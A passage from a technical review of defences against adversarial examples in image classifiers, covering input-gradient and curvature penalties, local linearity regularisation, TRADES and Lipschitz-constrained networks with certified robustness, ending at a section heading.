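Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this method as a defence, with the squared length ‖g‖₂² as the penalty. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on house numbers and on notMNIST, a set of letters in different typefaces. The penalised networks did well on FGSM images made for other networks, and at large perturbations they generally did better than networks trained on FGSM images. However, they seemed vulnerable to FGSM images made for them, which also fooled all the other networks.

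These results are weak evidence of robustness by later standards. The accuracy tests used single-step attacks, and Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the penalty strength based on performance against transferred images.

An input-gradient penalty limits only how fast the loss changes. Other penalties limit how fast each output changes by acting on the Jacobian, the table of each output's derivatives with respect to the inputs. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the length of the Jacobian's longest row, the steepest slope of any single output. Building the whole Jacobian would take too much time and memory, so the method estimates this length from products of the Jacobian with chosen vectors. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

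### Why a small gradient is not enough

The first-order formula can be badly wrong even if the network's scores are linear in the input, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores. Suppose a two-class network classifies an image with a margin of 6, and the worst permitted perturbation lowers the margin by 8. At a margin of 6, the probability of the wrong class is 0.0025. The slope of the loss is the slope of the margin multiplied by this probability, so the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.0025 × 8 = 0.02. In fact, the margin falls to −2, the network misclassifies the image, and the loss rises to 2.13. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming harder to fool.

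Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, state what a small gradient leaves out. Let m be the margin, here measured between the network's output probabilities, and let ω(ε) be the largest error that the first-order approximation of the margin makes within the limit. No permitted perturbation can change the label if

m ≥ ε × (dual norm of the margin's gradient) + ω(ε).

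A large margin, a small gradient and a small approximation error are therefore together enough for robustness. Nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimate it from samples, so the resulting bounds are not proven.

They also found a way to avoid double backpropagation. For the squared ℓ2 penalty, they take a short step of length h from the picture along the gradient's direction d and compute

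((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)².

This finite difference is close to ‖g‖₂² when h is small. It needs only two ordinary rounds of backpropagation. Because it uses the loss at a second point, it also discourages sharp bends in the loss between the two points.

Finlay and Oberman tested CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with four attacks, including one that does not use gradients. A network trained with a squared ℓ1 penalty had 91.0% accuracy on clean images and 41.3% under attack with changes of up to 8/255, compared with 83.7% and 54.0% for a network of the same design trained with seven-step adversarial training. Training took 5.2 hours with the penalty and 12.1 hours with adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman put the difference in robustness at about 5 points, but their figures show a difference of 12.7 points at 8/255. At 2/255, where the approximation error matters less, the penalised network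 was only 1.7 points behind a network adversarially trained for that limit.

Their ImageNet networks took 33 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards, but were much less robust. The most strongly penalised network left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 52.8% of images at 2/255 and 95.9% at 8/255.

### How far the linear approximation reaches

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how far the linear approximation holds in image encoders, the parts of networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers before any classification. They moved pictures in random directions and compared the change in the encoder's output with the change that the Jacobian predicts. Across seven trained encoders, the median distance at which the prediction was off by more than 10% ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 brightness steps per value, whereas the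 usual ImageNet limit allows changes of 4 steps. The approximation held over an even shorter distance in the direction in which an encoder is most sensitive.

The DeepFool attack moves a picture just past the point where the decision boundary would be if the classifier were linear. For a linear classifier, its first step would therefore always change the label. In tests on four ImageNet classifiers, the first step did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, although the median change in the score difference was 66% to 94% of the linear prediction. These steps were tiny, with median sizes of 0.06 to 0.13 brightness levels.

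Adversarial training hardly extended this range, which stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 brightness steps in ResNet-50 networks trained under ℓ2 limits from 0.03 to 5. As the limit rose, the average squared change predicted by the Jacobian fell by a factor of about 1,700. The output therefore changed far less, but was no closer to linear relative to its slope.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a method with a similar limitation. It derives harmful directions from which units are active on the unaltered picture, instead of searching for them. On inputs with 784 values, seven directions accounted for about two thirds of the harm from adversarial perturbations. Training took less computation than adversarial training with three PGD steps, but was substantially less effective when the perturbation limit was large. Large perturbations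 switch many units on or off, so a description based on the originally active units no longer holds.

### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, extended the approximation to second order. Suppose that the loss has to rise by c before the label changes, that the gradient has length ‖g‖₂, and that ν is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the loss is exactly quadratic near the picture, the smallest harmful perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at least

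(‖g‖₂/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1).

With c = 1 and ‖g‖₂ = 1, a loss without curvature gives a distance of 1. The bound falls to 0.5 with a curvature of 4 and to 0.2 with a curvature of 40, although the gradient at the picture is the same in all three cases.

They then looked at how adversarial training affects curvature by training an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on DeepFool images. With perturbations limited to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0.2% to 56.9%, and the curvature of the loss fell sharply. FGSM was now almost as effective as PGD, leaving 61.0% accuracy, as expected for a loss with little curvature.

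To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds a multiple of

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂²

to the clean loss, where z has length 1 and points in the FGSM direction. The loss usually curves strongly in that direction, so one comparison of gradients captures much of the curvature. Each training step takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for adversarial training against a strong attack.

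After 20 epochs of CURE, a wide network that had started with no robust accuracy reached 41.4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. An attack that estimates the gradient from the outputs alone did no better than PGD, so there was no obvious sign of gradient masking. Since the network never trained on the loss at attacked images, low curvature seems to explain part of its robustness.

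This is compatible with the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed fragility on networks whose scores are too linear, whereas CURE reduces the curvature of the loss. In the example with a margin of 6, the scores were linear, but the loss curved sharply because the perturbation moved the margin so far. If the cross-entropy loss stays nearly linear across the whole permitted range, the scores cannot have moved much.

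### Penalising the error of the linear approximation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, turned this into a bound. They define γ as the largest error of the first-order approximation within the limit:

γ = the maximum of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·g| over all permitted δ.

For any permitted perturbation δ, the loss changes by at most |δ·g| + γ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and γ bounds the error of the linear approximation. For cross-entropy, |δ·g| is itself at most √(2γ/p), apart from a further approximation error, where p is the probability of the correct class. A small γ therefore limits both the first-order change and the remainder. For example, if p is 0.9 and γ is 0.02, the first-order change is at most about 0.21, ignoring the further approximation error.

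Their local linearity regulariser, LLR, uses a few gradient steps to find the perturbation δ* at which the linear approximation is worst. It then minimises

L(x) + λγ + μ|δ*·g|,

where λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. This is still a search at every training step, but it can be much shorter than in adversarial training. With two steps, adversarial training produced a CIFAR-10 network with a jagged loss surface and 0% accuracy under a strong attack. A network trained with two search steps and only the γ penalty kept 44.50%.

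On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two search steps kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training, both on 128 processors. Qin and colleagues measured these accuracies on only 1,000 images. They also left out the attack that was strongest in their CIFAR-10 tests, because it would have taken days to run. At 16/255, both methods kept only about 6% accuracy.

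Qin and colleagues found that γ fell from about 10 to about 0.1 when adversarial training used at least four steps instead of one or two. This is compatible with what Szymkowiak and colleagues found, that adversarial training does not extend the linear range. If every change in a function shrinks to a tenth, so does γ, but the relative error at each distance stays the same. Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured encoder outputs, not the loss. Robustness depends on the absolute error, because the margin that an attacker has to erase does not shrink when the error does.

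### TRADES

TRADES penalises the change in the network's output instead of its derivatives. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so a permitted perturbation can change the label. If a classifier mislabels 15 of 100 pictures and an attacker can change the label of another 32, the robust error is 15% + 32% = 47%.

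Training cannot minimise these shares directly, because they jump as single pictures cross the boundary. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace the boundary error with the average of

the maximum of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) over all x′ within ε of x,

where f is the score, whose sign gives the class, λ is a positive constant, and φ is a decreasing function such as log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The product f(x)·f(x′) is negative when the two inputs get different labels, and φ is then greater than 1. The average is therefore never smaller than the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bound they build from this term is as tight as a bound can be if it has to hold for every classifier and every distribution of data.

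With more than two classes, TRADES minimises

L(θ, x, y) + β × the maximum of D(p(x), p(x + δ)) over all permitted δ,

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two such lists differ. Suppose that the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean picture, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the perturbed one. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. With β = 6, the penalty is 1.36, on top of a clean loss of 0.11. A larger β puts more weight on stability and less on clean accuracy.

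TRADES has to find the maximum with a PGD-style search, so it saves little computation compared with adversarial training. Its penalty compares the perturbed output with the clean output, whereas adversarial training compares the perturbed output with the correct label. If a network classifies a picture of a cat as a dog with the same confidence before and after every perturbation, the TRADES penalty is zero. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this as the problem that led to MART, a variant that treats misclassified pictures separately.

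### Comparing the penalties

RobustBench lists these CIFAR-10 results. The natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and the boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 15.08% | 31.84% |
| LLR | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% | 13.72% | 33.44% |
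| CURE | ResNet-18 | 83.11% | 38.50% | 16.89% | 44.61% |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79% | 0.26% | 6.21% | 93.53% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 12.86% | 43.10% |
| PGD training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% | 14.66% | 31.92% |

The entries use networks of different sizes. In the names of the wide networks, the first number is the depth and the second is the width factor. The TRADES entry also uses a slightly smaller limit of 0.031 (about 7.9/255). The leaderboard may have mislabelled CURE's network, because the entry's clean accuracy matches the one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report for a WideResNet-28-10, not the 81.2% they report for a ResNet-18. If so, CURE had the advantage of a large network and still scored nearly 15 points less than TRADES.

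Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks trains the network's input derivatives to look like natural images, instead of penalising their size. Its robust accuracy is almost zero, which is evidence against making the derivatives look like images but little evidence for or against penalising their size.

Qin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same WideResNet-28-8 with each method:

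| Method | Clean accuracy | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

PGD training came first under the strong attack and third under the strongest one, which tried every wrong class in turn. The strongest attack seems reliable, because it gave 52.81% accuracy for the LLR network on the leaderboard, almost the same as AutoAttack. LLR's lead is small, and on the leaderboard PGD training with early stopping does about as well as LLR and TRADES, though it uses a larger network. CURE is the only method in this table that trains without an iterative search, and it is the least robust.

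### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

By 2020, gradient penalties seemed clearly inferior to adversarial training on large images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revived them in 2024 with a Swin-B transformer on ImageNet. They started from an ordinarily trained network and continued for 100 epochs on unattacked images, minimising

0.8 × L(θ, x, y) + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × ‖g‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. Here σ = 0.225 is the constant by which they divide the pixel values before the network receives them. They computed the penalty exactly, by double backpropagation, and tested the result with AutoAttack:

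| Training | Clean accuracy | Limit 1/255 | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 5 | 1.85 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 8 | 2.94 |

The gradient penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy with about 63% of the computation per batch. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch, and every PGD step adds two more passes.

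The gap between the two methods grows from 0.4 points at a limit of 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected from an approximation that is most accurate close to the picture. However, the adversarially trained model was trained for 4/255 and might have done better at the smaller limits if it had been trained for them. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the gap stayed below ten points at every limit up to 32/255. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

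Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a rebuttal in 2025 or 2026, so the result still depends on one group's experiments. Because those experiments used AutoAttack, gradient masking is a less likely explanation for the result than it was for the results of the early gradient penalties.

### Smooth activation functions

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success to the network's activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that its units apply. ReLU has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Swin transformers use GELU, a similar function without a corner. SiLU, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is also smooth. To isolate the effect, they took a trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLU units, retrained it briefly to recover its accuracy, and then applied both methods:

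| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | PGD training: clean | PGD training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. In a ReLU network, the input gradient depends on which units are on, so a small change to the weights can switch a unit and make the gradient jump. Double backpropagation cannot account for these jumps because the slope of ReLU is constant on either side of zero, so the penalty produces poor weight updates. Training also failed on smooth networks if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes, which may explain some earlier failures.

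Some gradient penalties work with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman used standard ReLU units on CIFAR-10 and reached 41.3% at 8/255. Their finite difference compares the loss at two points, so it can capture a unit switching on or off between them. This may be why their networks trained successfully, though their data set and penalty also differed.

The benefit of smooth units for adversarial training seems to vary. When Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), in a WideResNet-40-8, robust accuracy rose from 46.89% to 49.79% with PGD training but fell from 50.84% to 50.53% with TRADES.

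The best activation may be less smooth than the usual choices. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the sharpness α of functions such as x/(1 + e^(−αx)), which is SiLU when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. This function's largest second derivative is α/2. With three forms of adversarial training, including TRADES, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, compared with 0.5 for SiLU. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once and did not test gradient penalties, which may need smoother activations because training with them requires differentiating the gradient.

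### The direction of the gradient

In robust networks, the input gradient is large mainly along the edges of objects, whereas in ordinary networks it looks like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether this pattern contributes to robustness. They trained a Swin network to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each picture, without penalising the gradients' size. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved.

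This is surprising, because an attack's first-order effect depends on the gradient's size as well as its direction. The failure of Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks on CIFAR-10 also shows that training gradients to look natural does not reliably make a network robust. The gradients may have become smaller as a side effect of being aligned with edges, or smooth units may have helped here too.

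### Cost compared with single-step training

By the same count, a gradient penalty needs five passes per batch, compared with 16 for seven-step PGD training and four for single-step adversarial training. Wong and colleagues' single-step method kept 30.18% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet at 4/255, close to the 30.00% that the ResNet-50 with GELU units and a gradient penalty kept under AutoAttack. The training recipes and attacks differ, so these figures do not show which method is better. A practical advantage of the penalty is that it worked without the random start that single-step training often needs to delay a collapse. Training the same Swin transformer with both methods would show whether that advantage justifies the extra pass.

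## Networks whose output can change only at a limited rate

Some researchers build networks whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate anywhere in the input space. The scores from a single ordinary prediction are then enough to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the predicted class. A gradient penalty flattens the loss around the training pictures but gives no such guarantee for a new picture.

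### From a rate of change to a certificate

Let F(x) be the list of class scores that a network gives to an input x. The network is L-Lipschitz if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs. The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant. If it is 3, an input change of length 0.1 can change the list of scores by a length of 0.3 at most.

Suppose that the predicted class y leads every other class by at least m. The certificate for ℓ2 perturbations takes four steps:

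1. A perturbation δ changes the list of scores by some list Δ, whose length is at most L‖δ‖₂.
2. The lead of class y over another class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference is at most √2‖Δ‖₂ in size. It reaches that value when one score falls by as much as the other rises and no other score changes.
4. The lead therefore stays positive as long as √2 × L‖δ‖₂ is less than m.

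If a network's output changes at a rate of at most L, and its highest score exceeds the next highest by a margin m, its prediction cannot change when the input moves by less than m/(L√2). With L = 1 and m = 0.5, this radius is about 0.35. Brau and colleagues stress that this proves the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to find by multiplying the layers' constants. If one layer increases distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they increase them by a factor of at most 6. For a linear layer Wx + b, the constant is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart.

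The product of the layers' constants can be far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose the first layer doubles one value and halves another, and the second layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. In a network of 20 layers with a constant of 2 each, the bound is about a million, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

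Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this waste. All their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector, and the product of any number of them has a constant of exactly 1. Most networks of this kind therefore use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers.

### A small constant is not enough

Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 makes its Lipschitz constant 1,000 times smaller. The margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radius does not change. A network that gives every picture the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it cannot tell pictures apart.

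A large margin is not evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but an input change of about 0.07 in ℓ2 distance can reduce it to zero, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 103. A 1-Lipschitz network is certified robust within a radius of 0.24 on the same picture, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

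A useful certificate needs both a constraint on the network and a training method that produces large margins under that constraint.

### A penalty that pulls weights towards orthogonality

An early method adds the constraint to the cost function. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, penalise each weight matrix by

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²,

which is zero when W is orthogonal. Minimising this fully after every training step would take too long, so they take one small step:

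W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The step changes each singular value s to s + β(s − s³), which raises values between 0 and 1 and lowers values above 1. With β = 0.0003, the setting used for CIFAR-10, one step lowers a singular value of 1.5 only to 1.4994. These changes add up over thousands of steps, and the trained networks' singular values cluster tightly around 1.

Residual networks add a layer's input to its output. The sum of two 1-Lipschitz functions can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the network's constant can double with every such sum. Parseval networks therefore use a weighted average instead.

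On CIFAR-10, the Parseval network reached 96.28% clean accuracy, slightly above the 95.63% of an ordinary network with the same basic design. Its gains under FGSM, a weak, single-step attack, were modest. When FGSM changed each picture by about 1% of its Euclidean length, the Parseval network had 81.76% accuracy and the ordinary one 76.62%. When the change was about 2.2%, their accuracies were 69.10% and 67.21%, while adversarial training raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 84.87%.

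Cisse and colleagues reported no robustness certificates. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives an upper bound of 1 on the Lipschitz constant of a network trained with their penalty, but this holds only if the penalty reaches zero. If each of 28 layers had a spectral norm of 1.02, the bound would be the product of those norms, 1.74.

### A layer that is always orthogonal

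Later methods compute the weight matrix from free parameters with a formula that gives an orthogonal matrix whatever the parameters are. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

and training adjusts V. P is the projection onto the space that the columns of V span. It is symmetric, and projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P. Hence

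WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

Geometrically, W reflects its input: it reverses the part that lies in the span of V and keeps the rest.

If a layer has two inputs and V is the column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5, and P has the rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). An input of (3, 1) becomes (1, −3), which has the same length, √10. If an attacker changes the input to (3.1, 1), the output becomes (1.06, −3.08). The output changes by (0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.1, the same as the change to the input.

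If the next step is a ReLU activation, the two outputs become (1, 0) and (1.06, 0), only 0.06 apart. Shrinking the distance doesn't break the limit on the rate of change, but it also weakens the differences between classes that produce the margins. Networks of this kind therefore often use MaxMin, which sorts each pair of values in descending order. Both pairs here are already in that order, so the outputs stay 0.1 apart.

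During training, the algorithm differentiates through the formula and updates V by ordinary gradient descent. V must have fewer columns than rows, because if it were square and invertible, P would equal I and W would equal −I for every V, leaving nothing to learn. Even with a narrower V, W is always symmetric, so a single layer cannot represent a 90-degree rotation, although two reflections in a row can. For a convolution, Lai and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the picture and the filter, apply the formula at each frequency, and transform the result back.

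Another way to construct an orthogonal matrix is to take the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, where θ can be any square matrix. Networks that use this method for convolutions add up only the first few terms of the exponential's infinite series. Lai and colleagues warn that this approximation may produce layers that are not exactly 1-Lipschitz, and their own formula does not need it.

### An optimiser that keeps the weights orthogonal

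The formula still adds work to every training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead learns the weight matrix directly and changes how the optimiser updates it.

An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to W, which generally destroys orthogonality. In two dimensions, adding a step of size 0.1 at right angles to each column stretches the columns by a factor of 1.005. After a thousand such steps, they would be about 145 times too long. Hu and colleagues instead remove the part of the gradient that would change lengths, turn the rest into a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, and update

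W ← W exp(A).

In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation, so the columns turn without stretching.

A is small when the learning rate is small, so they replace the exponential with I + A + A²/2 whenever the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. This approximation stretches a vector by less than two parts in ten million per step. They use more terms for larger steps, and reset all singular values of W to 1 once per epoch.

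This optimiser does not work directly on convolution filters. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the picture and possibly changes the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions, and instead shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Because these operations are simple, Hu and colleagues could train networks with up to two billion parameters.

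### Training for large margins

For a 1-Lipschitz network, certifying a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, takes a margin of 0.20. A hinge loss,

max(0, L√2ε − m),

penalises every picture whose margin m falls short of this target. At a target of 0.20, a margin of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.15, and any margin above 0.20 gives none. A smoother alternative subtracts an offset, such as L√2ε, from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. The network then has to win by more than the offset to achieve a low loss.

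GloRo, a method by Leino and colleagues, adds an extra class that means "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus L√2ε, so it is the highest exactly when the margin is too small to certify the prediction. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, trains the network for both accuracy and certification.

Margins cannot all grow without limit. If two pictures from different classes are 1 apart, and the network labels both correctly, their certified radii can add up to at most 1, because no point can be assigned to both classes. Lai and colleagues similarly argue from learning theory that a Lipschitz constraint limits how well a network can fit a demanding margin loss, and conclude that training should not use capacity on pictures that already have large margins. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is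 the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset. With β = 2, the factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.9.

On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284. On ImageNet, changing only the loss raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 from 35.3% to 36.6%.

### Whether the constraint limits what a network can express

In principle, the constraint still allows almost any labelling of images. Dividing the scores of any Lipschitz network by its constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that assigns the same labels. For two classes, an ideal score would be the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificates equal the true distance to the nearest error or change of label.

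Whether a network can produce such a function depends on its components. For example, the absolute value |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the first layer, which turns x into the pair (x, −x), has a spectral norm of √2, and so does the layer that adds the two results. Scaling both layers down to a norm of 1 leaves |x|/2, which has half the slope and therefore half the certified radius. With MaxMin, the network can compute the full |x| under the same limit, because MaxMin sorts the scaled pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2 and a final layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 turns that into |x|.

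Brau and colleagues describe two general results about which functions these networks can approximate. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with a sorting activation can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function when the ℓ∞ norm measures distances. This result does not carry over directly to ℓ2 certificates. Murari and colleagues later proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate all such functions even with ReLU. Both results cover only functions with a single output, so the case of many classes is still open.

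A theorem of this kind does not specify how large the network has to be, and in practice size strongly affects accuracy. When Hu and colleagues increased the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 on 400 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Part of the earlier networks' poor performance therefore came from their small size rather than from the Lipschitz constraint.

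### Certified accuracy of recent networks

Lai and colleagues built BRONet from their reflecting layers. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with LipNeXt and AOL, a 2022 network with almost orthogonal layers. None of them used extra training images, and all radii are ℓ2 distances.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 0.28 | Certified, radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
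| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

AOL is the least accurate on clean pictures but the most accurate at the largest radius. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised accuracy at radii of 0 and 0.14 but lowered certified accuracy at the larger radii, a drop that Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. With computer-generated training pictures, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii.

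An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, so the gap in clean accuracy has almost closed when extra pictures are available. The gap is still wide on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76% and the largest LipNeXt has 57.0%. That LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at a radius of 0.14, while BRONet has a clean accuracy of 49.3% and certifies 37.6%. A LipNeXt trained for a radius of 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and certifies 22.4%. Randomised smoothing certified 52.4% at that radius in tests by Sun and colleagues, but its guarantee is probabilistic and requires thousands of predictions per picture.

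The certified radii are small. A change of one brightness step to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ2 length of 0.22, so a certificate of radius 0.14 does not cover it. A radius of 0.42 covers changes of just under two steps to every value, while the usual ℓ∞ test allows changes of eight steps.

Some networks appear to be more robust under attack than their certificates can prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certified the predictions of a small CIFAR-10 network for 46.1% of test pictures at a radius of 0.141, and attacks changed the prediction for at least 33.4%. Whether the predictions for the other 20.5% are robust is unknown, probably because the product bound is loose.

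### A bound that training only encourages

A Lipschitz constant does not support a certificate if the network only approximately satisfies it on sampled inputs. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) studied classifiers that compare a picture with one typical example, or prototype, per class. A network first converts the pictures into short lists of numbers, and the classifier chooses the class of the nearest prototype. If the prediction is the same for all lists within a distance r of a picture's list, and the network is L-Lipschitz, then the prediction is also the same for all pictures within r/L of that picture.

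To limit L, the maximum rate at which a network's output can change, one training method adds Gaussian noise to each training picture and applies a penalty if the output moves by more than a target value of L times the length of the noise. With a target of 0.032, the output exceeded this limit on 95% of sampled CIFAR-10 pairs. It moved by an average of 0.081 times the length of the noise, so using the target to calculate the radius within which the classification cannot change would give a radius at least 2.5 times too large.

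The true error could be much larger, because random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction. Khan and colleagues therefore call their results empirical and report no certified accuracy.

Those results are mixed. On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.20, while versions without it fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 79.18% to 76.49% and left the average ℓ2 change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed at 0.194.

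### Attention layers

Transformers lead on many image tasks, but their attention layers are not Lipschitz. An attention layer replaces each image patch's list of numbers with a weighted average over all patches. The weights depend on products of one patch's numbers with another's. Products can grow like x², whose slope, 2x, has no upper limit. The slope of an attention layer is also unlimited when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

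Because pixel values are bounded, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on real images, but a useful certificate needs a small one. Some designs replace attention's dot products with negative squared distances, which gives a finite bound that worsens as the number of patches grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but uses shifts instead of attention.

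### Certificates that were wrong

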